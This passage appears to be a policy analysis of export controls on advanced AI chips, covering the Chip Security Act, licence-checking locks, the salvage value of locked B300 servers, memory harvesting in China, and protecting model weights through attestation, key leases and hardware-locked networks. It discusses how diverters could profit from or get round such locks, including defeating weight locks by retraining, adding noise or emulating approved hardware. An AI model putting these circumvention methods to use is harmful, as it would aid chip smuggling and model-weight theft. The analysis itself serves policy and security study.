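The customer installs the software and can presumably remove it. Nvidia would then receive no more reports from those GPUs, but the GPUs should keep working, since the company says it puts no kill switches in its products. CBS News mentions no penalty for removal. Nvidia could send someone to the site or refuse to sell the customer more chips, but neither would disable the chips that had already left.

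Missing reports are still useful if somebody is expecting them. A GPU that stops reporting may be broken, in storage or on its way to China, so the next step is to ask the owner for an explanation. This requires a record of who is supposed to have each chip. CNAS (2025) proposes that companies notify the Commerce Department of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. With such a record, officials could also tell a lawful resale from diversion.

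### The Chip Security Act and Foster's licence

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, Eastland reports. At that point negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress had not passed the bill. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed very little, so the version a House committee approved in March 2026 is a good guide to its terms.

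That version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Audits and pings would both qualify, and the department would choose. The rule would apparently apply to chips already abroad only when they next changed hands or crossed a border.

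Within the same year, the department would have to issue a rule requiring that it be notified of any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, including cases of tampering. The people responsible would first have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Removing tracking software could then become reportable. If the Act became law in December 2026, these duties might not start until December 2027. The department could take about four years to require more advanced mechanisms.

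The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimates that the Act would require ten more Commerce employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Ten people could easily be too few. If the rule covered a million chips and one in a thousand failed a check each month, they would have to follow up 1,000 cases a month, as well as write regulations and process licence applications.

The Chip Security Act "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a device works), according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Under this clause, a chipmaker could still add a kill switch, although the fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that the clause prohibits them.

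In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster, the Act's co-sponsor, was planning a bill both to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae, his planned 2027 bill would add a requirement that each advanced processor verify its licence before connecting. How well this worked would depend largely on how often the chip repeated the check. If it checked only once, a buyer could obtain the licence in Malaysia and then move the chip.

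The industry disputes that even tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the association's objection.

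### What a delay is worth to the diverter

If the authority refuses renewals as soon as it learns of a diversion, and the holder has no spare licences, then

longest use after diversion = time to detection + length of one licence

The Supermicro case suggests a realistic time to detection. The servers that allegedly went to China in late April and early May 2025 had been gone for about seven months when the officer inspected the dummies and about ten months when prosecutors brought charges. Investigators may have known earlier, but nine months, or 270 days, is a reasonable assumption. With an 18-day licence, the diverter could use the chip for 288 days, or 20% of a four-year useful life.

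Those 288 days are probably worth more than 20% of the chip's value, because they are the first days of its use. A new accelerator gives its user an advantage over competitors still waiting for theirs, and better chips are on sale within a year or two. The last column of the table assumes that the value of a day's use halves every two years.

| Time to detection | Longest use | Share of a four-year life | Share of the chip's value in use |
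|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25 days | 2% | 3% |
| 30 days | 48 days | 3% | 6% |
| 90 days | 108 days | 7% | 13% |
| 270 days | 288 days | 20% | 32% |
| 540 days | 558 days | 38% | 55% |
| 880 days | 898 days | 61% | 76% |

The last row roughly matches the time from the alleged start of the Supermicro scheme in October 2023 to the charges in March 2026. The halving is an assumption, and the recent rise in the price of old A100s suggests that chips may lose value more slowly. If so, the true share is closer to the figure in the third column.

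The speed of detection can therefore determine whether smuggling is profitable. In the earlier example, the smuggler spent 60 on a chip whose full use was worth 100 and whose parts were worth 20. A buyer who expected 288 days of use would pay about 40 if every day were worth the same, or 52 if early use were worth more, and the smuggler would lose money in both cases. He would break even if detection took about 19 months under the first assumption or about 12 months under the second.

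A laboratory that wants to train a model may care less about how long the chips last. It could finish three three-month training runs within 288 days and keep the resulting weights after the chips stopped, so a lock that takes effect after nine months may come too late to matter.

Faster detection helps much more than a shorter licence. Cutting the licence from 18 days to 7 would shorten the diverter's 288-day delay by 11 days. If officials detected the diversion after 30 days instead of 270, the delay would shrink by 240 days. Four spare licences would lengthen it from 288 to about 360 days.

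The authority could avoid most of the delay by renewing a licence only after the chip had passed a recent location check, because nobody would then need to discover the diversion. A chip in Shenzhen could not respond to the landmark in Johor quickly enough, so it would receive no new licence. Unless the holder had spare licences, the chip would stop within 18 days, which is about 1% of its useful life. An honest owner's chip might fail the same check because of a poor connection, and chips in a data centre with no outside connection could not take it. In both cases, an inspector would need to visit before the licences ran out.

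## Estimating what a locked AI chip is worth in parts

Once a diverted chip has stopped for good, its holder can still sell whatever the lock does not disable. The earlier examples set this salvage value at 20% of the price of a working item, for both phones and chips, but that is much too high for an AI server. The parts of a locked server would probably sell for less than 2% of what a working one now costs in Shenzhen, and less than 10% of what one costs in the United States.

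### What the lock disables

An AI server contains many parts besides accelerators. Nvidia lists the main components of its DGX B300 as eight B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, two Intel Xeon host processors, two terabytes of ordinary memory and twelve power supplies. The server also has ten solid-state drives and eight fast network ports, according to Nvidia's product page.

Each GPU is a package that holds several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI distinguishes the logic die, which does the calculations, from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and moves it to and from the logic die. The HBM sits beside the logic die in stacks of chips. The licence checks described earlier would run inside the package, so the lock would remain if a workshop moved the package to another board.

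| Part | Does a lock on the accelerator stop it? | Possible reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Yes | None while the lock holds |
| High-bandwidth memory | Only while it is in the locked package | In another maker's accelerator, if someone can remove it intact |
| Accelerator board | No, but it has little use without a working GPU | Small components for repairing other accelerators |
| Power supplies, fans and heat sinks | No | Similar servers |
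| Network cards | No | Most servers, if the card is separate |
| Host processors | No | Any server with the right socket |
| Ordinary memory | No | Any server that takes the same type |
| Storage drives | No | Almost any server |

Network hardware varies between manufacturers. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes a B300 server with eight integrated network chips and two separate network cards. A thief could resell the cards easily, but the integrated chips would be much harder to reuse.

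The logic die, which the lock disables, is cheap to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the die accounts for less than 15% of the production cost of a B200, the model before the B300, while the HBM costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Even if a workshop recovered the memory in perfect condition, it would recover only 9% of that price. Most of the rest pays for the design and for a working chip, and the lock removes the value of both.

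Memory also accounts for most of the component value. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Repair and rebuilding in China

China already has workshops with some of the skills that harvesting parts would need. About a dozen companies there were repairing restricted Nvidia chips in July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. One firm in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another put its capacity at 200 a month. Most of their work was on H100s, some of which had been running around the clock for years. Nvidia cannot legally service these chips in China, so their owners cannot rely on a warranty.

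The report is good evidence that the trade exists, but the monthly repair figures come from anonymous business owners who sell the repairs. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a nonstarter, both technically and economically, but hundreds of paid repairs a month, if accurate, would be evidence against that claim.

These firms repair chips that have no lock, and none of the services that Reuters lists involves one. They replace fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and swap broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* adds that they can probably replace small electrical components and resolder a GPU package to its board, but that nobody can mend a cracked die or a package whose internal layers have separated. A successful repair restores a chip to its full price, whereas harvesting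 a locked chip yields only parts.

Repairers might still buy locked accelerators for spare parts, but their repair fees limit what they could pay. One firm charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per GPU, which had to cover labour and testing as well as parts. If each of the eight accelerators in a locked server supplied the parts for one repair, those parts would be worth at most $22,400 in total, and probably much less.

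*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers are also repurposing gaming cards for AI work and paying up to $82,000 for servers with five-year-old A100s. Memory is much of the appeal. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron), citing the Financial Times, reports that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 yuan in the first half of 2026.

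Rebuilding a gaming card shows that a workshop can handle delicate parts, but it is weak evidence that the workshop could harvest parts from a B300. A gaming card's memory chips are soldered around the processor, where a technician can reach them, whereas a B300's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the processor package. A rebuilt card also needs a working processor, which a locked accelerator lacks.

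### Recovering high-bandwidth memory

The best-known account of HBM recovery involves packages that were apparently designed to be taken apart. The United States restricts exports of HBM to China, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that the ban covers loose stacks and that companies may still ship a chip containing HBM if its computing performance is low enough. According to SemiAnalysis, the distributor CoAsia Electronics sold Samsung's HBM2E, an older type, to the chip-design company Faraday. Faraday had the memory packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped the packages to China, where companies could remove the memory by melting the solder.

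SemiAnalysis thinks the packages used weak solder that melts at a low temperature. In a later report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call the packages non-functional chips and believe the shipments stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed them. They base this on the companies' revenue, which had returned to normal.

Foreign memory has reached Chinese accelerators. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and found an older generation of HBM and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. This does not show that anyone had harvested the memory, because Chinese companies had bought millions of loose stacks before the restrictions took effect.

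Memory is much harder to recover from a finished Nvidia accelerator. The manufacturer chose its solder to survive years of heat, and each memory stack has thousands of microscopic connections. In its cost model for the B200, Epoch AI assumes that the manufacturer cannot recover the dies or the memory when a new package fails testing, even though a factory with the best equipment in the industry has a strong reason to save $2,900 worth of memory if it can. A workshop would face the same difficulty, although it might accept a higher failure rate than any factory would.

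### The salvage value of a B300 server

The salvage share depends first on the price of a working server, which has risen quickly. The Next Web (2026) put the price of a B300 server in China at around 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, in April. By November, traders in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

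Asking prices may be well above what buyers pay. In The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the Washington Post's investigation, one trader says that the same server cost $2 million two months earlier and that demand will fall very low above a certain price. World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* warns that some online offers may be frauds and that most people who claim to have stock are middlemen. The calculation therefore uses two values of P, $3.2 million (the middle of the November range) and $1.1 million (the June price used earlier).

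Samsung charges about $1.50 per gigabit for HBM3E, the type in the B300, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the server's HBM would cost

8 GPUs × 288 GB × $12 = about $27,600

if it were new. For used parts, the recovery rate is the share of the new price that the seller receives after breakage and the buyer's discount. If half of the stacks survive removal and the survivors sell at half price, the recovery rate is 25%. That is a guess, and a generous one if Epoch AI is right about failed packages.

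The other parts are easy to remove, so the table assumes a recovery rate of 70%. It also assumes that ordinary memory costs the same per gigabyte as HBM3E, and that the processors, drives, separate network cards and power supplies cost $40,000 new.

| Part | Price new | Recovery rate | Salvage value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 2,304 GB | $28,000 | 25% | $7,000 |
| Ordinary memory, 2,048 GB | $25,000 | 70% | $17,000 |
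| Host processors, drives, network cards and power supplies | $40,000 | 70% | $28,000 |
| Logic dies, packaging and accelerator boards | Not needed | 0% | $0 |
| Total | | | $52,000 |

A salvage value of $52,000 is 1.6% of the November price, 4.7% of the June price and 9.5% of the American price of about $550,000. The $40,000 figure is the least certain, but doubling it would raise the share of the November price only to 2.5%. If every part in the table sold at its full new price, the total would be $92,000, or 2.9% of the November price.

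Memory may soon cost much more. The Tribune reports that Samsung is asking between $4 and $5 per gigabit for HBM4, the next generation, and that the research firm TrendForce expects average HBM prices to rise by 121% in 2027. If HBM3E and ordinary memory both tripled in price, to $36 per gigabyte, the salvage value would rise to about $100,000, still only 3.1% of the November price. Ordinary memory would account for most of the increase, because much less of the HBM survives.

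### What the smuggler and the cargo thief would earn

These figures can replace the illustrative ones in the earlier formula. The smuggler's outlay, A, is $550,000 for the server plus the same $110,000 as before for shell companies, false papers and freight. The cargo thief's outlay is still $55,000. An attempt to unlock a server costs $110,000 (C) and succeeds a quarter of the time (u = 0.25). Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars per server.

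| Diverter | P | A | Profit with no lock | Profit if nobody can unlock it | The same, with memory prices tripled | Profit with the weaker lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler, June price | 1,100 | 660 | 440 | −608 | −560 | −456 |
| Smuggler, November price | 3,200 | 660 | 2,540 | −608 | −560 | 69 |
| Cargo thief, June price | 1,100 | 55 | 1,045 | −3 | 45 | 149 |
| Cargo thief, November price | 3,200 | 55 | 3,145 | −3 | 45 | 674 |

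If nobody can open the lock, the smuggler loses more than $550,000 on each server whatever happens to memory prices. The cargo thief roughly breaks even, whereas in the earlier example he made a profit of 15% of the server's price. His result depends on how much he is assumed to spend. A gang that spent only $20,000 per server would still make $32,000 from the parts, but that is about 1% of what an unlocked server would bring in at the November price, and the risk of prison is the same.

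The weaker lock gives a more worrying result. In June it would have cost the smuggler $456,000 per server, and by November he would have made a small profit. The chance of success he needs to break even is

u = (A + C − S) ÷ (P − S)

which falls from 69% at the June price to 23% at the November price. Traders attribute the price rise to tighter export controls. Successful enforcement can therefore weaken the deterrent effect of a lock, because each server that someone does manage to unlock is worth more.

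But a smuggler is unlikely to receive the full street price. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group made about $21 million, or $284,000 per server, by sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, World Journal reports. If the group also spent $660,000 on each server, it sold each one for about $944,000 and would have needed to unlock four in five to break even. The group may have sold before prices rose, or middlemen may have taken the difference between its price and the street price.

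### Why phones are worth more in parts

A phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the phone, because its value is spread over many parts that other phones need. In an AI server, most of the value depends on the accelerators' ability to compute. The black-market premium widens the gap between the value of a working server and the value of its parts, because buyers will pay six times the American price only for working accelerators, not for parts such as power supplies.

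Phone parts also have far more buyers, because millions of people break their screens and repair shops everywhere can fit used ones. A locked server's drives and ordinary memory have a broad market too, since any data centre can use them. The HBM could interest only the few companies that design accelerators and have access to an advanced packaging plant. Those companies may want it badly, but a seller with so few possible customers has little bargaining power.

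Recovering HBM from an accelerator also takes far more skill than removing parts from a phone or server. It requires precise heating, equipment to test each stack, and a factory that can bond the working stacks to a new processor. A phone repairer can learn to remove a display with hand tools, and removing a server's memory modules is even easier. A thief with a few pallets of servers would sell the parts that are easy to remove and probably discard the accelerators.

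Built-in identifiers on components do not yet give thieves much trouble. A recent iPhone warns its user when a display comes from a locked phone, but an ordinary server does not check the serial numbers of its drives and memory modules against a list of stolen parts.

Serial numbers can still help investigators. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that Bloomberg found one for a rack of Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai company's loan documents. Reporters entered it into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made the rack, but Gigabyte refused to say who had bought it. The number was useful because the rack was whole and its owner had written it down for a lender. If a thief broke up a server, an investigator would have to trace each part separately.

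### Memory for another maker's accelerators

The low salvage value helps deter diversion, but it does not show that locking chips denies computing power to whoever obtains them. A government or chipmaker that cannot buy enough HBM may care little about its market price. If it can move the memory from locked chips to its own accelerators, it gains some computing power without unlocking the chips.

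Huawei had a shortage of this kind. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China had obtained 13 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight per chip. They expected China to run out of foreign stacks by the end of that year, while its factories could make many more logic dies than the available memory could supply. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

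Suppose that 100,000 locked B300s are in China. Each has eight memory stacks, so if half survive removal, they yield 400,000 stacks. That is enough for 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, and equal to a fifth of CXMT's forecast output for 2026. If each of those accelerators did a third of the work of a B300, they would replace about 17,000 of the locked chips, so the lock would have denied about 83% of the computing power instead of all of it.

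Even 17% depends on several favourable assumptions. The survival rate of one half is the same generous guess as before. The B300's memory is newer than the type TechInsights found in the 910C and not interchangeable with it, so the recipient would need a processor designed for HBM3E. It would also need logic dies that were otherwise idle for lack of memory. Epoch AI argues that even greater production by China's own memory makers will not close Huawei's gap in chip volume, so a few hundred thousand salvaged stacks would not close it either.

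Diverting servers just for their memory would make no financial sense. At the American price, a server that yields 32 usable stacks costs about $17,000 per stack, compared with about $430 for a new one from Samsung. Smuggling loose stacks would be far cheaper. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million of them before the export restrictions took effect, which AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values at over $1 billion, or more than $140 each. Harvesting makes sense mainly for someone who already has locked accelerators and has given up on unlocking them.

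### Locking the memory to its processor

Apple's method of pairing parts would not stop another chipmaker from reusing memory from a locked chip, because it relies on the receiving device to check each part. If Huawei put memory from a B300 into an Ascend chip, it would have no reason to make its own processor reject the memory.

The memory would have to authenticate the processor. The bottom layer of an HBM stack handles communication with the processor and could include a small authentication circuit. After assembly, the factory would pair each stack with the processor beside it. Whenever the accelerator started, the stack would send the processor a random number and stay off unless it received a reply that only that processor could compute.

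This would make a harvested stack useless to anyone who could not alter the circuit or extract the processor's secret. The check would run only at start-up, so it should not slow the chip much. The manufacturer would lose little flexibility, since it apparently cannot reuse memory from failed packages.

Reliability is a larger concern. If the authentication circuit in each stack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during the server's life, the chance that at least one of the 64 stacks failed would be

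1 − 0.999^64 = about 6%

and a single failure could disable an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. Designers could add spare circuits, at some cost in space. They would also need the cooperation of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three large suppliers. If only one of them added the lock, chipmakers short of memory would look for the others' stacks.

A lock on HBM would affect few repairers, because few can replace a stack. The Shenzhen firms that advertise repairs to GPU memory might lose some work, and companies that recycle retired accelerators would lose a source of income if harvesting stacks became practical. An authorised release for retired chips would preserve that income, but thieves could try to forge or steal the authorisation.

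The case for pairing the server's ordinary memory is much weaker. It would cut the salvage value by $17,000, raising the smuggler's loss from $608,000 to $625,000, which is unlikely to deter him. Data centres would also need the manufacturer's permission to replace a faulty memory module or buy a used one.

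## Binding model weights to approved hardware

Weights are data, so a thief can copy them without taking the original, and anyone with one readable copy can make any number more. Encryption makes weights a little more like hardware, because a stolen file is useless without its key.

A single failure does far more damage with weights than with chips. Suppose a developer installs the same model at 100 customers' sites, and at each site there is a 1% chance that someone extracts readable weights. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one readable copy is

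1 − 0.99^100 = about 63%

If a chip lock fails on one chip in 100, the other 99 stay locked. But one readable copy of a model's weights can be duplicated for everyone, so the number of places where a developer installs the model can matter as much as the strength of the lock in each place.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a developer can run a private model on a customer's servers. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the decryption key. The customer can then keep the encrypted weights on ordinary drives.

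To start the model, the server launches the developer's software inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the server cannot read. The software collects signed evidence about the main processor, the GPU, the security settings and itself, and sends it to a key service. The service rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, altered software and disabled security features. If the evidence passes, the service releases the key.

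The model's key has to reach the protected software without anyone reading it on the way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the evidence includes a temporary public key. The key service encrypts the model's key with this public key, so only the software that sent the evidence can recover it. The software then decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

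In this arrangement, the weights are readable in two places, the main processor's protected memory and the GPU, and a weakness in either could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, while the main processor passes on data it cannot read. The weights would then be readable only in the accelerator, leaving one protected area to attack instead of two.

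Unlike some simpler designs, a key service can refuse a request for the key. In the scheme described earlier for devices outside data centres, each device recovers the key from a secret in its own fuses. A thief who takes the device therefore also gets a working copy of the model, although the copy runs only on that device.

But Nvidia's list of reasons for refusing a key does not include the server's location or its holder's identity, so a diverted server with genuine GPUs and unaltered software would still receive the key. Each GPU has its own identity key and certificates, according to Nvidia's product terms, so the developer can write a stricter policy that names individual GPUs. The policy could also require a recent location check before each key release.

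### Renewal and expiry

Nvidia's published steps end when the model starts accepting requests. Its *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* adds an "emergency disablement" that stops the release of keys, but a server that is already running has its key and, unless something else stops it, can keep using the weights until it restarts.

A key lease would close this gap. The software would erase the key and the weights after a set time unless the key service renewed the lease. If the customer removed the instruction to erase them, the altered software would fail its next attestation. The lease would also need a clock that the customer could not set back, as a chip licence with an expiry date does.

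Frequent renewal does not have to slow the model much. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype, built on Intel processors and H100 GPUs, in which attestation adds a few milliseconds per request if the system reuses recent results for a reasonable time. Reliability is a bigger concern. With a one-hour lease, an outage of the key service lasting more than an hour would stop every honest customer's model.

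Attackers could also target the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a cloud account is the most convenient place for a developer to run it, but anyone who takes over that account could give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs a key. A 24-hour lease limits this protection because the service would have to come online at least once a day.

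Some customers want no outside connection. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines, the developer loads the keys into a key service on the customer's premises. Someone who acquired the whole site would also acquire that service, which might keep releasing keys. To keep control, the developer would have to make the local service depend on regular approval from outside.

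### Commercial models on customers' premises

Companies already offer models in this way. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Google's Gemini models would run in customers' own data centres, and claimed that confidential computing would let model owners guard against unauthorised access and tampering. CIO Dive later reported that Google Cloud's business customers could use Gemini on their own premises.

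In May 2026 Nvidia said that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs, and that SpaceXAI would also bring its latest models to customers' sites, with weights "protected end to end". Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* lists the models on offer as Gemini 3 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives a smaller example, the speech company Deepgram, and claims that Deepgram's weights stay encrypted throughout active use on customers' premises. That claim is loosely worded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that weights have to be decrypted before a model can compute with them, because methods that work on encrypted numbers are still too slow.

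Nvidia makes the boldest claim, that the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights even when the model runs on the customer's premises. This is in the introduction to Nvidia's guide for these installations, last updated in June 2026. Nvidia also reports, based on its July 2026 benchmarks, that a protected model can run at 98% of its unprotected speed in the best case.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well the protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered sources, because Nvidia has not published full specifications and much of the software is proprietary.

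Whether the developer's control is exclusive depends on what the customer does to the machine. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the system stops administrators from reading protected memory, taking unencrypted weights from drives or attaching debugging tools. It does not claim that the system stops physical attacks, side channels (signals such as timing or power use that reveal secrets) or a compromised administrator of the key service. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a protected cloud service for Cohere's models, also excludes attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware.

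Researchers with physical access have defeated some protected-memory systems. The exclusion of such attacks matters most after diversion, when the holder can work on the server undisturbed. Nvidia's claim of exclusive control is therefore reasonable if a customer attacks only through software, but not if the customer is willing to tamper with the hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets out five levels of security for model weights. The top two are for models dangerous enough that states might try to steal them, and both require protection against physical attacks. A system whose maker excludes physical attacks from its threat model appears to fall short of both levels when it runs on a customer's premises.

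### Networks that need a key to compute

Another approach is to design the model so that its weights give wrong answers on unapproved hardware, even if someone can read them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design of this kind, the Hardware Protected Neural Network by Chakraborty and colleagues. The model's developer trains the network with a secret key that is also stored in the approved chips. In a simple version, each bit of the key could determine whether the chip reverses the sign of one number inside the network. The weights would adjust to those reversals during training, so the network would compute the wrong results without them.

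Clifford and colleagues tested locks that use features of the hardware in place of a stored key. One relies on pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero so that suitable chips can skip them and run faster. The developer trains the network to minimise

loss = error in the approved setting + (5 − error in the unapproved setting)²

The first term keeps the model accurate at the approved level of pruning. The second pushes its error at another pruning level towards 5, where its answers are no better than guesses. The table gives some of the results. Guessing would be right 1% of the time in CIFAR-100, where the network sorts images into 100 classes, and about half the time in SST-2, where it decides whether a sentence is positive or negative.

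| Network and task | Unapproved pruning | Accuracy in approved setting | Accuracy in unapproved setting | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 25% | 76% | 1% | Still below an unlocked network |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 76% | 1% | Mostly recovered in about five passes through the data |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 69% | 6% | Still below an unlocked network |
| BERT, SST-2 | 50% | 92% | 49% | Recovered about as fast as an unlocked network learns |

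The lock usually reduced the approved user's accuracy little or not at all, but in the ResNet50 example it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Retraining broke some locks and not others. The researchers measured retraining in passes through the training data, so these results do not show how well an attacker with only a small share of that data would do. Some locked networks also recovered much of their accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the weights. Adding noise takes far less effort than retraining, so a developer would have to test each locked network separately.

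A thief could also leave the network as it is and use software to imitate the approved hardware. This slowed OPT-2.7B, a small language model, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The thief would need about twice as many GPUs to do the same work in the same time, which is a nuisance for a small company but unlikely to stop a state.

Clifford and colleagues also propose stronger locks that scramble the weights using a fingerprint of the approved hardware. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. GPUs of the same type can share it, so weights locked to the A100 would run on a diverted A100. Another fingerprint, taken from the state of a chip's memory at start-up, can identify a single device, and the researchers consider it infeasible to reconstruct without that device.

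These locks leave a serious gap when hardware is diverted. The researchers assume that the attacker has the locked weights but not the approved hardware, whereas the holder of a diverted server may have both. The locks are better suited to slowing down someone who steals only the weights file, and the researchers say that none of them provides security on its own. The networks in the table are also tiny by current standards. ResNet18 has just over 10 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), while Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion.

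### A server with a 24-hour key lease

In a hypothetical case, a server runs a commercial model on a 24-hour lease. The developer operates the key service elsewhere, and the chips have no lock of their own.

| What happens | What the new holder has of the weights | How long the model runs | What else the new holder obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted while powered off | The encrypted file | Not at all if the developer refuses a new lease, otherwise until someone notices | A working server |
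| Diverted while running | Readable weights in protected memory until the lease ends | Up to 24 hours, or 12 on average | A working server and the model's answers from those hours |
| Weights copied in readable form beforehand | A complete copy | Indefinitely, on any suitable hardware | The ability to make more copies, even without the server |
| Resold lawfully | At most the encrypted file | Not at all, unless the buyer makes an agreement with the developer | The working server that the buyer paid for |

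Most diverted servers would be powered off for shipping, which erases the key and the readable weights from memory. The new holder would then have to request another lease. If the key service checks only the hardware and software, it will grant the request. With the nine-month detection time used earlier, the holder could then run the model for 271 days.

The developer is more likely to notice that a server has been moved than an authority that issues chip licences for months at a time. A server that renews its lease every day misses renewals while it is in transit. After a week without a renewal, the developer could ask the customer for an explanation and require a location check before the next lease. Some missed renewals would have innocent causes, such as a repair or a network fault.

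A running server might change hands if a new owner took over the building, or if the customer secretly let a banned company use the machine from abroad. If the developer learned of the change before the next renewal, the lease would limit the loss to a day at most. But during that day, the decrypted weights would be inside a machine that the new holder might be able to tamper with.

The lease does not protect readable copies that already exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that developers normally train models outside protected environments, which leaves unencrypted weights behind. They recommend destroying these weights once the encrypted version is ready, because the unencrypted weights may be easier to steal, and warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection. A developer who keeps a readable copy for further training has to guard it at least as well as any customer's server.

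A lock on weights harms the lawful buyer much less than a chip lock does. The server can still run any other model, so the buyer loses access only to a model that the sale never included. A smuggled server can also run other models, so a lock on weights does not deter chip smuggling. At the June price used earlier, the smuggler would still make $440,000 per server, the same as without the lock.

### Partial copies, derivatives and imitations

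Unlike a locked phone or server, an encrypted model has no parts to sell, though readable fragments of a model could be sold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, so the owner might interrupt a theft partway through.

A thief who obtained only half of a model's layers would probably get nonsense from them, because each layer of a neural network uses the results of the one before. With enough computing power, the thief could try to train replacements for the missing layers, but it is unclear how much this would save compared with training a new model. Some models have a fairly separate component, such as one that converts images into numbers, which might work in another model, much as the display of a stolen phone might work in another phone.

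Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) can change all of a model's weights, producing a complete model that keeps most of what the original learned. An unencrypted copy of this model is almost as valuable to a thief as the original, so a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model this way has to keep the result encrypted too. Fine-tuning can also produce a small separate file of adjustments, which has little use without the original weights.

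Derivative models complicate the question of who may release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data may count as the owner of the result. That organisation would presumably want to keep using its version, while the original developer would want to be able to cut off a diverted server. They would have to agree in advance whose refusal to release the key would be enough to stop the model from running.

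Imitation is a larger gap, because a model's answers must be readable to be useful. A customer can collect many of them and train another model to give similar ones. Clifford and colleagues concede that hardware locks do not prevent this, although they expect it to be expensive. At an assumed speed of 10,000 tokens per second, a server would produce 864 million tokens in a 24-hour lease, and a customer who had not yet aroused suspicion could continue for months.

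Running the model on the customer's premises makes imitation harder to detect. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can notice a customer sending millions of systematic questions. In Nvidia's design, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, and Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends not recording them by default. This protects the customer's privacy but removes the best evidence of imitation. The developer could build a request limit into the approved software, but a limit low enough to prevent imitation might also make the model less useful to honest customers.

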